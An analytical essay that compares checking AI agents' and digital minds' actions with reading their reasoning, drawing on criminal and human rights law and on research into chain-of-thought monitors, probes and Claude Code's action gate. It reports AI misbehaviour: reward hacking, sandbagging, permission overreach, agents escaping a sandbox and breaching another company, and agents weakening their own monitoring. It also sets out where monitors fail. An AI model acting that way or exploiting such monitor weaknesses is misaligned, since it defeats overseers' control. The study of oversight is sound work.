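# Checking a computation's actions and outputs instead of its reasoning

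## Where in a computation a rule can be checked

Anyone who wants an AI system to obey a rule has to decide where in its computation to look for violations. The rule can cover the system's conduct, such as the orders it places, the computing power it acquires and the text it sends out, or it can cover the reasoning that comes before. The choice already matters for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands on a person's behalf. It would matter more for digital minds, which run on computers and may have moral status, meaning that their interests may count for their own sake. No published study seems to measure the gains and losses from this choice for digital minds. The evidence comes from current AI agents, law, the theory of enforcement and cryptography, so applying it to digital minds is an extrapolation.

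### Two rules for a vaccine researcher

Suppose a digital mind works as a vaccine researcher. To be good at preventing outbreaks, it has to reason about how one could start, including how somebody could start one on purpose. A government wants to be sure that no computation helps to cause mass death, and it considers two rules. The thought rule bars any reasoning step that describes a way to cause mass death. The action rule bars unlicensed orders for listed biological material from leaving the computation.

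The thought rule forbids much of the researcher's work, because a step that describes a route to an outbreak in order to close it off still describes that route. The government could add an exception for preventive aims, but the verdict would then depend on intent, which is harder to establish than content. Historians and novelists would also break the rule, as would a digital inspector who has to judge whether a step in another mind's reasoning describes a way to kill.

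The action rule lets the researcher think through any scenario and forbids only ordering listed material without a licence. It still forbids some innocent conduct, such as an order from a laboratory whose licence lapsed yesterday. It also does not cover material missing from the list, or a written method that the researcher sends to somebody else, which would need a separate rule about outputs.

Both rules are rough drafts of a compliance predicate, a precisely stated test that a computation passes or fails. In *Proof-carrying data*, Chiesa and Tromer (2012) use the term for a test that every step of a computation must satisfy and that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time. *Breaking the O(√n)-Bit Barrier*, a 2020 cryptography paper, uses the same idea and limits the test at each step to that step's own input and the data entering and leaving it. What a predicate can forbid therefore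 depends on which record it receives. An action-level check applies a predicate to the actions, resource acquisition and outputs that cross the computation's boundary. A cognition-level check applies one to written reasoning or internal states.

### Five places to look

| Checking point | What an inspector sees | The vaccine researcher at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Numbers inside the running system, or scores that a classifier computes from them | Activity associated with dangerous biology, on most working days |
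| Reasoning trace | The text the system produces before it acts or answers | Notes on how an outbreak might begin and how to stop it |
| Proposed actions | A command or request that has not yet taken effect | A draft order to a supplier |
| Resource acquisition | Changes in the money, computing power, access rights or materials that the system controls | Purchases and laboratory access over several months |
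| Outputs | Text, files and data that leave the system | A vaccine design, a report to a health agency |

In a neural network the internal states are activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. The usual tool for checking them is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score for some concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as a diagnostic tool and became safety monitors, which can detect high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text. A probe gives an inspector a score for a concept its makers chose beforehand, rather than a thought she can read. The vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner would plausibly both score high on a probe for dangerous biology, since both are thinking about it. An emulated human brain would have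 simulated neurons instead of these activations, so a probe for it would need separate evidence that it works.

The reasoning trace, called the chain of thought in language models, is easier to read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor as an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. They give a structural reason to expect the trace to be informative. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through the layers and can return to the lower layers only through text the model has already written. A sufficiently long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the trace. This guarantees only that some of the reasoning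 appears there, and the incriminating part may stay in the activations.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this kind of monitoring. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, be in readable language, and reflect the computation the model performed. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour from the trace, and must do so better than a monitor that sees only actions. The first condition looks less secure than it did in 2025. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors and can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

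The next point where a rule can be checked is an action gate, which examines a proposed action and can block it before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's programming agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the gate had become the standard setting on most subscription plans. The gate receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but it is "reasoning-blind by design" because the designers removed the agent's own prose and the results that its tools return. They worried that the agent could write a persuasive justification and that the gate would accept it. As a result, if the agent asks to delete a job, the gate lacks the context to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

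Tests so far don't make clear how much an inspector loses by seeing only actions. When Anthropic put the agent's prose and the tool results back into the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a set of cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found, by contrast, that two monitors caught modestly fewer harmful tasks without access to the chain of thought. In one example, a monitor that saw only low-level actions judged a stealthy, unauthorised task benign. In rare cases, though, the reasoning misled the monitor in that study too. The two findings may be compatible, because an overeager agent's prose tends to justify its next step, while a single click or keystroke reveals little about its purpose.

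Resource acquisition is worth monitoring separately because it changes what the system can do later. In one incident that Anthropic reports, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Acquisitions can also look harmless individually but not when added together. A trajectory rule, which applies to a whole sequence of actions, helps here. One example would be a yearly cap on the researcher's orders of listed material. Claude Code's gate also has a simple trajectory rule, which returns the decision to a human after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

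Whether an output is acceptable depends largely on its destination. The same code can go to a team's private repository or to a public website, so Anthropic's gate checks an upload's destination before allowing it. The researcher's report to a health agency would raise the same issue if it were addressed to a stranger. The checking points overlap somewhat. For example, an order to a supplier is a proposed action, an attempt to acquire a resource and an outgoing message. The most important division is between what crosses the computation's boundary and what stays inside.

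### Faults in the rule and faults in the detector

Overbreadth is the share of legitimate conduct or thought that a rule forbids even when the detector applies it without error. The term comes from American free-speech law, under which courts can strike down a statute for forbidding a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the state could properly punish what the challenger said. Detector error is a wrong result from the instrument that applies the rule.

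Even a perfect mind reader enforcing the thought rule would flag the vaccine researcher every day. Each flag would be correct, because the researcher's reasoning does describe ways to cause mass death. The rule is overbroad, and the government would have to change it because a better detector can't fix that.

Anthropic's gate shows both faults, a wrong rule and a wrong verdict, at a small scale. It comes with more than twenty rules for what to block and a list of exceptions for harmless actions that match a blocking rule, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. Without that exception, a classifier that blocked the installation would be applying the rule correctly, so the designers had to fix the rule itself. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the rule was sound but the classifier reached the wrong verdict. It identified the danger, such as a mass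 deletion, and then mistook something in the session for the user's consent.

A check's false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of real violations it flags. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the gate had a false positive rate of 0.4%. On 52 real cases of an overeager agent, it had a true positive rate of 83%. The sample is small, and the 17% it missed is only about nine actions. The gate's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of the innocent commands. Adding the second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more violations.

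Human reviewers make detector errors too, and they missed more dangerous commands than the gate did in the one large test that Anthropic reports. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered fifty or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false positive rate for the testers or the gate.

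A little algebra keeps the two faults apart. Let *o* be the overbreadth of a rule, *m* the share of legitimate but forbidden cases that the detector misses, and *e* the share of legitimate and permitted cases that it flags by mistake. Then

false positive rate = *o*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *o*)*e*.

With a perfect detector, *m* and *e* are both zero, and the false positive rate equals *o*. Because of the first term, a detector that gets better at finding descriptions of mass death, and so has a lower *m*, flags the vaccine researcher more often. Anthropic's 0.4% includes every harmless action that the gate blocked, whichever fault caused the block.

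The remaining quantity is the base rate, the share of real violations among the cases a check covers. When it is very low, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is small. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overstepping to test on because an agent first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session. Real plots to cause mass death are presumably far rarer.

### Why the choice matters for a society of digital minds

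*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Somebody could create, imprison or mistreat such a mind entirely within a machine, and a powerful AI might even do this to conscious beings inside its own thoughts. If most people and most economic activity were digital, ordinary laws would also have to apply inside computers. Human legal systems don't enforce laws uniformly, since police overlook things, prosecutors drop cases, and judges can consider why somebody broke the law. A predicate built into every computation applies without exception to every thought of every copy of every mind, so a badly drawn rule does its damage each time. The paper suggests a digital inspector with full access to a private computer, who reports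 whether criminal activity is going on and then discards its memories of the inspection. This would protect privacy, but if the thought rule were law, the inspector would still have to report the vaccine researcher, because the rule itself is too broad.

Cryptography can show compliance without giving an inspector access. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, the owner of a public number *N*, used as a key for digital signatures, proves knowledge of two secret primes whose product is *N* without disclosing them. In the terminology of ZKProof (2018), a standardisation initiative, *N* is the instance, the primes are the witness, and the relation is the set of permissible pairs of instance and witness. The relation expresses the rule, and the parties have to define it formally before anyone can prove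 anything. This looks feasible for the action rule. The instance could contain the list of materials, the register of licences and a digital fingerprint of the order log, while the log itself stays secret as the witness. For the thought rule, somebody would have to define "describes a way to cause mass death" so exactly that a program could decide whether any reasoning step meets the definition. A classifier could stand in for the definition, but the proof would then establish only what the classifier's output was, even if that output was wrong. Chiesa and Tromer, whose proofs were still too demanding for practical use when they wrote, call the search for useful compliance predicates "a problem in its own right".

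There are three main views on where to check a rule. The first is that rules should apply only to actions, resource acquisition and outputs, and that reasoning should not be examined. The second is that checks should also cover reasoning, because a dangerous plan may appear there before it appears in any action. The third is that inspectors may read reasoning to decide where to look, but only acts count as violations.

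## The case for checking only actions, resources and outputs

Supporters of checking only a computation's actions, resources and outputs can cite a long legal tradition against punishing thought. They can also point out that good reasoning contains many sentences the reasoner neither believes nor intends to act on. Lawyers developed the legal tradition for humans, so each reason behind it needs to be tested separately before it can support claims about digital minds.

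### Why courts wait for an act

The Roman jurist Ulpian held that nobody suffers punishment for thoughts, a maxim preserved in the Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of legal writings. Its modern form is the act requirement, under which a prosecutor must prove that the defendant did something, however wicked her intentions. In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), Mendlow argues that none of the usual justifications supports a complete ban on punishing thought. Once there is an act, courts do consider the defendant's state of mind, as with intent, attempt and conspiracy, but Mendlow argues in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020) that the proper target of punishment is always the act.

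The best-known justification comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who argued that courts can't search the heart and shouldn't punish what they can't know. Mendlow answers that we learn about each other's unexecuted intentions all the time, because people say what they plan to do and have a record of following through. Reading a human mind directly is still hard. A 2021 UN report on freedom of thought cited a brain-scanning study that inferred suicidal thoughts with 91% accuracy, but O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, point out that the data came from only seventeen people with such thoughts and seventeen without. A digital mind's states are already numbers in a computer, and whoever runs the hardware can copy them. Interpreting them remains difficult, but Blackstone's justification still applies less well to digital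 minds than any of the others.

The claim that mere thoughts are harmless is also weak. Mendlow argues that a considered intention to kill, held by someone with the means, can be as dangerous as reckless driving or keeping volatile explosives. Someone who intends to kill is committed to watching for an opportunity, and people tend to stick with decisions they have invested in. If a digital mind's copies all inherited such an intention, the danger would presumably be greater.

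R.A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, defends the act requirement by arguing that a responsible agent deserves the chance to change her mind before the state steps in. Mendlow objects that this assumes the intention isn't already a punishable wrong, which is what Duff needs to prove. The philosopher Herbert Morris makes a more practical argument that people would have no incentive to abandon an intention if the state punished them as soon as they formed it. This argument can apply to AI systems whether or not they have moral status. A system that expected to be shut down for a forbidden thought, and cared about this, would have little to lose by acting on the thought.

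Mendlow's own justification has two premises. The first is that people have a right of mental integrity, which protects them from direct and forcible interference with their minds. The second is that the state may punish a type of wrong only if it may in principle use force to stop wrongs of that type simply because they are wrong. Courts may therefore punish theft, since police may take stolen goods from a thief, but they may not punish a wicked intention, since police may not drug someone merely for having one.

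To test this, Mendlow imagines a device that reliably detects malevolent intentions and removes them without other damage, and concludes that using it on this ground would still violate the right of mental integrity. For a digital mind, such a device could be ordinary software, a predicate that halts or rewrites a computation whenever a forbidden thought appears. The right would rule this out directly, without the step about punishment, but only if the digital mind has the moral standing to hold such a right.

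The right also has an exception for public necessity. Mendlow would let police use a stun grenade to disrupt a terrorist's intention to detonate a bomb. He would even accept detaining people for a thought alone if the state could show that nothing less intrusive would remove the danger, though he doubts that it ever could. For digital minds, whether the exception applies depends largely on whether action gates work. If a gate can stop the vaccine researcher's unlicensed order, nobody needs to interfere with the researcher's thoughts. If a digital mind could cause a catastrophe without passing any gate, the exception might allow a check on its cognition.

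Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, gives a different reason to protect intentions. Part of thinking is believing and intending what one takes to be warranted, so a person with a moral interest in thinking also has an interest in her intentions, even odious ones. The argument would extend naturally to a digital mind that forms its intentions by deliberating, again if its interests count.

### The inner sphere in human rights law

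The act requirement limits punishment, but human rights law also restricts inspecting people's thoughts. Lawyers distinguish the *forum internum*, the inner mind, from the *forum externum*, where people express their thoughts. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains that states may limit expression for reasons such as public safety. They may not limit freedom of thought at all, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The UN report lists four possible attributes of this freedom: people need not reveal their thoughts, they may not be punished for them, their thoughts may not be impermissibly altered, and states must create conditions in which people can think freely. The first matters most to the action-only view, because a check that reads a mind's reasoning could breach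 it even if no punishment followed.

McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, argues that the purpose of protecting thought is mental autonomy, the ability to control one's own attention and deliberate thought. Impulses and images arise involuntarily, and people govern themselves by examining them and rejecting some. A rule against certain thoughts would often flag an impulse before the mind had finished dealing with it. This reason would apply to any digital mind that governs itself in a similar way. It may apply more strongly to a mind that runs on somebody else's hardware, because such a mind can't leave and may be unable to hide anything, and some academics whom ODIHR cites treat captivity and imbalances of power as grounds for absolute protection.

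Absolute protection of thought need not forbid all monitoring. *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* (Muñoz, 2024) contrasts two uses of a headset that records a bus driver's brain activity. Measuring fatigue could be useful to the public, but no common interest would justify searching the same data for the driver's politics or religion. Checking a digital mind for malfunctions might resemble measuring fatigue, while testing what it is thinking about would be closer to searching for political beliefs.

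However, the absolute wording is weak evidence of what lawmakers would choose for minds that they could read and that might be able to cause mass death. McCarthy-Jones recounts that some delegates who worked on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights thought inner freedom needed no protection because nobody could reach it. The US Supreme Court had said in 1942 that even the most tyrannical government was powerless to control the mind's inward workings. Governments gave up very little by making an absolute promise under those conditions, and courts have rarely had to apply it since.

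### Overbroad laws and private libraries

In *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940), an early case in the American overbreadth doctrine, the Supreme Court overturned a picketer's conviction because the statute outlawed peaceful protest. Since *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), a challenger has had to show that a statute is substantially overbroad compared with its permissible applications. Later rulings also require evidence from real conduct rather than fanciful hypotheticals.

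The usual justification is that people will keep quiet to avoid the risk of prosecution, so a broad statute suppresses even speech that no one would have prosecuted. The same reasoning applies to digital minds that know about a check and adjust to it. But a predicate that halts the computation stops innocent thoughts whether or not the mind fears the check. The legal scholar Richard Fallon prefers a different justification, that everyone has a right to be judged only under valid rules. This would apply to a digital mind if it had legal rights.

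The comparison in *Broadrick* carries over most easily because it doesn't depend on whether the computation has rights. A rule-writer can compare the innocent cases a rule catches with the guilty ones. The thought rule would presumably catch far more innocent thinkers than plotters. A court would want evidence of this, but no population of digital minds exists yet to provide it.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) concerned private possession of obscene material, which is closer to thought than public speech is. Officers with a warrant to search a man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film in his desk drawer. They watched the films there, judged them obscene and arrested him. Georgia law made it a crime to knowingly possess obscene material, even for someone who never meant to show it to anyone. The Court reversed his conviction.

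Georgia's arguments in that case resemble those a government might make for checking the reasoning of digital minds. The state said obscene films might lead viewers to commit sexual crimes. The Court found little empirical basis for this and compared the ban on possession to banning chemistry books because readers might make homemade spirits. It said the ordinary deterrents to crime in a free society are education and punishment for breaking the law. Georgia also argued that it needed the ban on possession to enforce its ban on distribution. The Court replied that easier enforcement couldn't justify restricting so fundamental a right. If digital minds held the same right, the same reply would apply to a government that wanted to read them to enforce its rules on their actions.

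The ruling has two relevant limits. The Court rejected the link between films and crime "given the present state of knowledge", so better evidence could change the answer. If researchers found that digital minds which reason about mass death often go on to attempt it, the comparison with chemistry books would fail. The Court also relied on private viewing posing no danger to children or the public. That is less certain for a computer, because Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could mistreat a conscious being entirely inside one.

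The Court adds in a footnote that governments may still make it a crime to possess narcotics, firearms or stolen goods. This fits an action-level check well, because it lets the state control dangerous objects and leave books alone. But in the same footnote the Court doesn't decide whether laws may ban possessing material that could be used to injure the United States, and it says compelling reasons may exist to override the right for such material. An exact method for making a weapon could qualify, even though it is only information.

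### The same sentence in a plan and in its rejection

Even if digital minds had no rights, rules about reasoning would be hard to write because the same words can serve many purposes. Suppose the vaccine researcher writes that an outbreak which started at a busy airport would reach several countries before the first diagnosis. The sentence could be a premise in an argument for testing travellers, a quotation from a threat, a line for a character in a novel, or the researcher's guess at what an attacker would think. A plotter might write the same sentence. Some reasoning also has to begin with what it rejects. A proof by contradiction supposes a claim to refute it, and a security review works out an attack to prevent it.

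The text that shows whether the reasoning adopts a plan or rejects it is usually elsewhere in the trace, perhaps many pages later. A predicate that receives only one step at a time can't take that text into account. One that receives the whole trace has more evidence, but it has to determine the purpose of the reasoning.

A distinction that Mendlow quotes from Duff shows why it is hard to avoid considering purpose. A fantasy can be complete without any action, whereas an intention is frustrated if the person never acts. The intention is generally more dangerous, yet both can contain the same description. Mendlow cites the American "Cannibal Cop" case of 2015 to show that telling fantasy from true intention is both important and difficult.

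Rules about actions are easier to write than rules about reasoning. Actions are fewer than thoughts, and many belong to types with details a program can read, such as an order's item, quantity and supplier. A program can determine whether an order is for something on a list of controlled materials, even if the list has gaps. A rule about actions also doesn't have to separate real orders from imagined ones, because an order that has reached the supplier is real, whatever the sender was thinking.

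Actions can be ambiguous too. Mendlow borrows an example from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, in which a man walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the hay, and only his confession can show which. A supporter of action-level checks can answer that the rule should ban flames near haystacks, whatever the motive. That rule also catches innocent smokers, but they can comply by walking a short distance away, whereas the vaccine researcher couldn't comply with the thought rule and still do the job.

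The claim that actions have types is strongest for orders, payments and access rights, weaker for a general command that can run any program, and weakest for text. A report that leaves the computation can contain quotations, suppositions and refutations, just as private reasoning can, so a rule about outputs has some of the same problems as a rule about thoughts. But it covers much less material, most of which the mind chose to send.

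### Where thought ends

An action-level check needs a boundary between the computation and the world, but it is hard to say where thought stops. Human rights law draws the line where somebody manifests a thought in speech or behaviour. O'Callaghan and colleagues object that some speech is part of thinking. A person who talks a problem through with a friend may be forming the thought as she speaks, rather than reporting one she already had. They also discuss the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that tools and notes outside the head can be parts of a mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers propose that a process in the world counts as thinking if we would have called it thinking had it happened in the head.

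Even ordinary human conduct can be hard to classify as thought or action. McCarthy-Jones describes a convicted sex offender who drove to a park in Lafayette, Indiana, watched children, had sexual thoughts about them and left without approaching anyone. The city banned him from all its parks. Three appeal judges decided that the ban punished him for pure thought. Eleven judges of the same court then reheard the case on the same facts and upheld the ban, ruling that the city had responded to his actions.

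McCarthy-Jones argues that diaries, notebooks and many internet searches count as thought and should have the same absolute protection as what happens in the head. He relies on three criteria from Clark and Chalmers: the person rarely acts without consulting the external resource, can easily get information from it, and automatically endorses what she finds. He thinks smartphone internet searches now meet these criteria for much of the population. The classification matters because privacy law, which would otherwise cover searches and diaries, allows exceptions.

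A language model's reasoning trace seems to meet at least the first two criteria better than most people's diaries, because a model's long reasoning has to pass through the trace. So the trace belongs inside the boundary, even though it is written down. The same goes for a notes file that a digital mind consults before each day's work, and for a calculation it runs in a separate program, much as a person would use pen and paper.

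Searches are a bigger problem because the vaccine researcher's query goes to somebody else's computer, and it can carry a stolen file or a message to an accomplice as easily as a question. If searches had absolute protection, a gate couldn't read the query even to check that it was a genuine search, so any system could send forbidden material by putting it in a query. McCarthy-Jones's proposal would therefore seriously weaken an action-level check if it were applied to digital minds without changes.

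The proposal would also change human law considerably. Mendlow notes that American courts can use a private diary entry to prove what a defendant intended, and absolute protection would presumably end this practice. McCarthy-Jones himself recognises that society might want exceptions, and imagines a judge granting a warrant to search a mind.

One repair would be to sort boundary crossings by whom they can affect instead of by whether they help the mind to think. Notes in storage that nobody else can read would count as thought, as would a calculation in a sealed environment with no network connection. A regulator could still cap the calculation's computing power, since that doesn't require reading it. A search on an outside server would count as an output and get ordinary privacy protection. The UN report similarly suggests that extended human thought may not need absolute protection if the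 right to privacy already covers it. However, some real thinking would lose its absolute protection, which McCarthy-Jones wants to avoid.

Messages between copies of one mind are harder to classify as thought or expression. They resemble inner speech if the copies together make up a single mind, but if each copy is a separate mind, every message is an expression and its recipient has a claim not to be manipulated by it. An action-level check can partly avoid this question by treating the copies as a group. For example, a trajectory rule could add up the materials, money and computing power that all of them acquire, without reading their messages. This works only while the messages stay on hardware that no one outside the group can use, and it lets a thousand copies plan together unobserved until one of them acts.

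### Engineers who distrust the agent's account

Some engineers choose action-level checks, such as Claude Code's gate, because they worry that an agent's own account could mislead the checker. Like Blackstone, they doubt the quality of the evidence. This reason is unrelated to freedom of thought, and they need not think it wrong to look at the agent's account.

If instruments for reading internal states became trustworthy, these engineers would have good reason to use them, but defenders of mental integrity who believe in a right not to reveal one's thoughts would consider a more accurate instrument a worse intrusion. The two groups might already disagree about a stored reasoning trace that no gate receives but that investigators can open after an accident. The engineers could accept it as a useful record, while absolute protection for the inner sphere would forbid opening it without the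 mind's consent.

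## The case for checking reasoning as well

People who want to check reasoning also want to keep checking actions. In their 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and many other organisations recommend monitoring the chain of thought "alongside existing safety methods". They accept that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour. They also recall that researchers in the mid-2010s expected to judge AI agents by behaviour alone, with no insight into the agents' goals, beliefs and plans.

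The trace may contain things that the outputs leave out because of how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for a good final answer and usually don't score the reasoning. A model that cheats would therefore lose reward if its answer admitted it, but not if only its trace did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the trace to a person's private thinking, which nobody punishes for "thought crimes".

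Korbak and colleagues also distinguish reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it merely tends to write down. Many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require written steps because they take planning. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but it might stop if it learned somebody was reading. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

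### Four reasons to read the reasoning

An action can be hard to judge even when it is fully visible. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of an agent that plants a bug somewhere in 10,000 lines of new code. A reviewer who sees only the code may never find it. In training experiments by Baker and others at OpenAI, agents often wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before they cheated, and a monitor that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. OpenAI expects this gap to widen as agents' actions become more complex.

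*Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), concludes that monitoring only actions provides a baseline where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but isn't enough on its own. The vaccine researcher's unlicensed order would be obviously incriminating, but a subtly altered vaccine design wouldn't be. The 25 experts interviewed for the report disagreed about whether action monitoring would prevent enough harm when combined with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious outputs, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

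Checking reasoning can also warn developers before a model acts harmfully. Korbak and colleagues note that models which pretend to have desirable goals often reveal this in the trace, so developers could learn of the problem "even if the model takes no misaligned actions". An action gate also works before the act, but it checks only the next step, whereas a trace might describe a plan weeks before the model carries it out. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for this kind of early monitoring.

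The warning is useful only if somebody reads it in time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their internal coding agents after a session had ended. OpenAI's review came about 30 minutes later, and by then a colleague might already have merged the code.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and tested it on a record of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Because the system reads internal activity,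 reasoning and tool use together, the replay doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed to the alert.

The same action can serve different purposes, and the reasoning behind it may show which. In one case that Korbak and colleagues cite, an agent explained that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. The bank would see a transfer much like one the account holder had requested. A bank can't ban transfers outright, as a farm can ban flames near haystacks regardless of the smoker's motive.

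A low test score doesn't show whether an AI model lacks an ability or is sandbagging, meaning underperforming on purpose. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning traces, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS.

Reading an agent's reasoning might also clear it of wrongdoing. Suppose the vaccine researcher suddenly orders three times the usual amount of a listed material, under a valid licence, and trips a trajectory rule. The trace may show that a freezer failed and ruined the stock. Korbak and colleagues mention a related use, in which developers read traces and find that a bug in the testing software caused an agent's apparent failure. OpenAI's monitoring has a stage for looking into such explanations. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an investigating agent takes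 each case that an AI reviewer flags, checks what the test was for and reconstructs the sequence of events.

This argument has the weakest support of the four, because a guilty agent could write an excuse, as the designers of Claude Code's gate feared. Suppose half of all flagged agents are guilty, and 90% of the innocent ones write a plausible explanation. If only 5% of the guilty ones do so, an agent with a plausible explanation has about a 5% chance of being guilty. If 60% of the guilty ones do, the chance is 40%, only slightly lower than the 50% chance before reading the explanation.

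In one AISI simulation, a monitor did worse when it read the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of an older model's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the result shows only that the effect can occur. Even an honest trace may not explain why a model acted as it did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Their reasoning pointed to misread instructions, but OpenAI says it still has no satisfying explanation.

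### Weighing violations caught against false alarms

A supporter can admit that checking reasoning would cause many false alarms and still argue that the stakes justify it. Let *V* be the extra violations that the check catches, *L* the loss from each, *F* the extra false alarms and *C* the cost of each. The check is worth adding if

*V* × *L* > *F* × *C*.

*V* and *F* depend on how common violations are. Out of *N* cases with base rate *b*, suppose the check raises the true positive rate by *d* and the false positive rate by *f*. Then *V* = *Nbd* and *F* = *N*(1 − *b*)*f*, and the condition becomes

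*L*/*C* > (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bd*).

In an invented example, a society runs a billion reasoning sessions a year, and ten of them involve real violations. Checks on actions catch six. Adding a check on reasoning brings the total to nine, but also flags another 0.1% of innocent sessions, or about a million. Each false alarm costs $50 of a reviewer's time, for a total of $50 million, so the added check pays for itself if each of the three extra violations would have cost more than about $17 million.

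| Kind of violation | Extra violations caught | Loss from each | Expected gain | Cost of false alarms | Add the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | $1 million | $3 million | $50 million | No |
| Mass death | 3 | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $50 million | Yes |
| Mass death, with a very weak check | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Mass death that an action gate would stop anyway | 0 | $1 trillion | $0 | $50 million | No |

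If a catastrophe caused a trillion-dollar loss, the false alarms would have to become 60,000 times as expensive to outweigh the three catastrophes prevented. The check would be worthwhile even if it had only a one in 10,000 chance of catching a single extra violation.

Engineers often set the trade-off differently. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, sets a maximum false positive rate, on the grounds that human reviewers' time is scarce, and then looks for the monitor that catches the most violations within that limit. This method ignores the size of the loss, so the same limit would apply to fraud and to mass death. A supporter of the stakes argument would reply that a society facing mass death should hire more reviewers.

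The burden of a false alarm also varies. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high false positive rate can still be useful if a developer can easily discard a flagged response and generate another. Human review takes more work, and the burden can grow faster than the number of alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Tired reviewers would presumably miss more real violations, which would also reduce *V*.

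### How far to trust the arithmetic

Nobody knows how often digital minds would plot to cause mass death, or how many of those plots a check on reasoning would catch. Korbak and colleagues say that most of the risk may come from an adversary trying to evade the monitor, so tests on today's models don't settle either question. When the loss is a trillion dollars, the case for checking reasoning depends on whether the chance of catching one more violation is one in 10,000 or one in 30,000, and no evidence can distinguish the two.

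A large enough loss also justifies poor checks, such as investigating sessions at random. Suppose the society investigated a random 0.1% of sessions instead of reading any reasoning. On average, this would catch 0.004 violations, out of the four that the action checks miss. At a trillion dollars per violation, the expected gain is $4 billion, or eighty times the cost of the false alarms. Satisfying the inequality is therefore weak evidence that a check is worthwhile. A fairer test is whether reading reasoning prevents more harm than an alternative with the same cost and number of false alarms, such as a stricter action gate.

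The loss term can also count against reading the reasoning. If doing so raised the share of missed violations from 19% to 51%, as in the AISI simulation, the society would miss about three more of its ten violations, losing about three trillion dollars more. The society could prevent this by letting the reasoning check add alarms but never cancel one raised by the action-level check. However, it could then no longer use the reasoning to clear the vaccine researcher who had a broken freezer. A supporter of reading the reasoning therefore has to choose between using it to clear innocent agents and guaranteeing that it never clears a guilty one.

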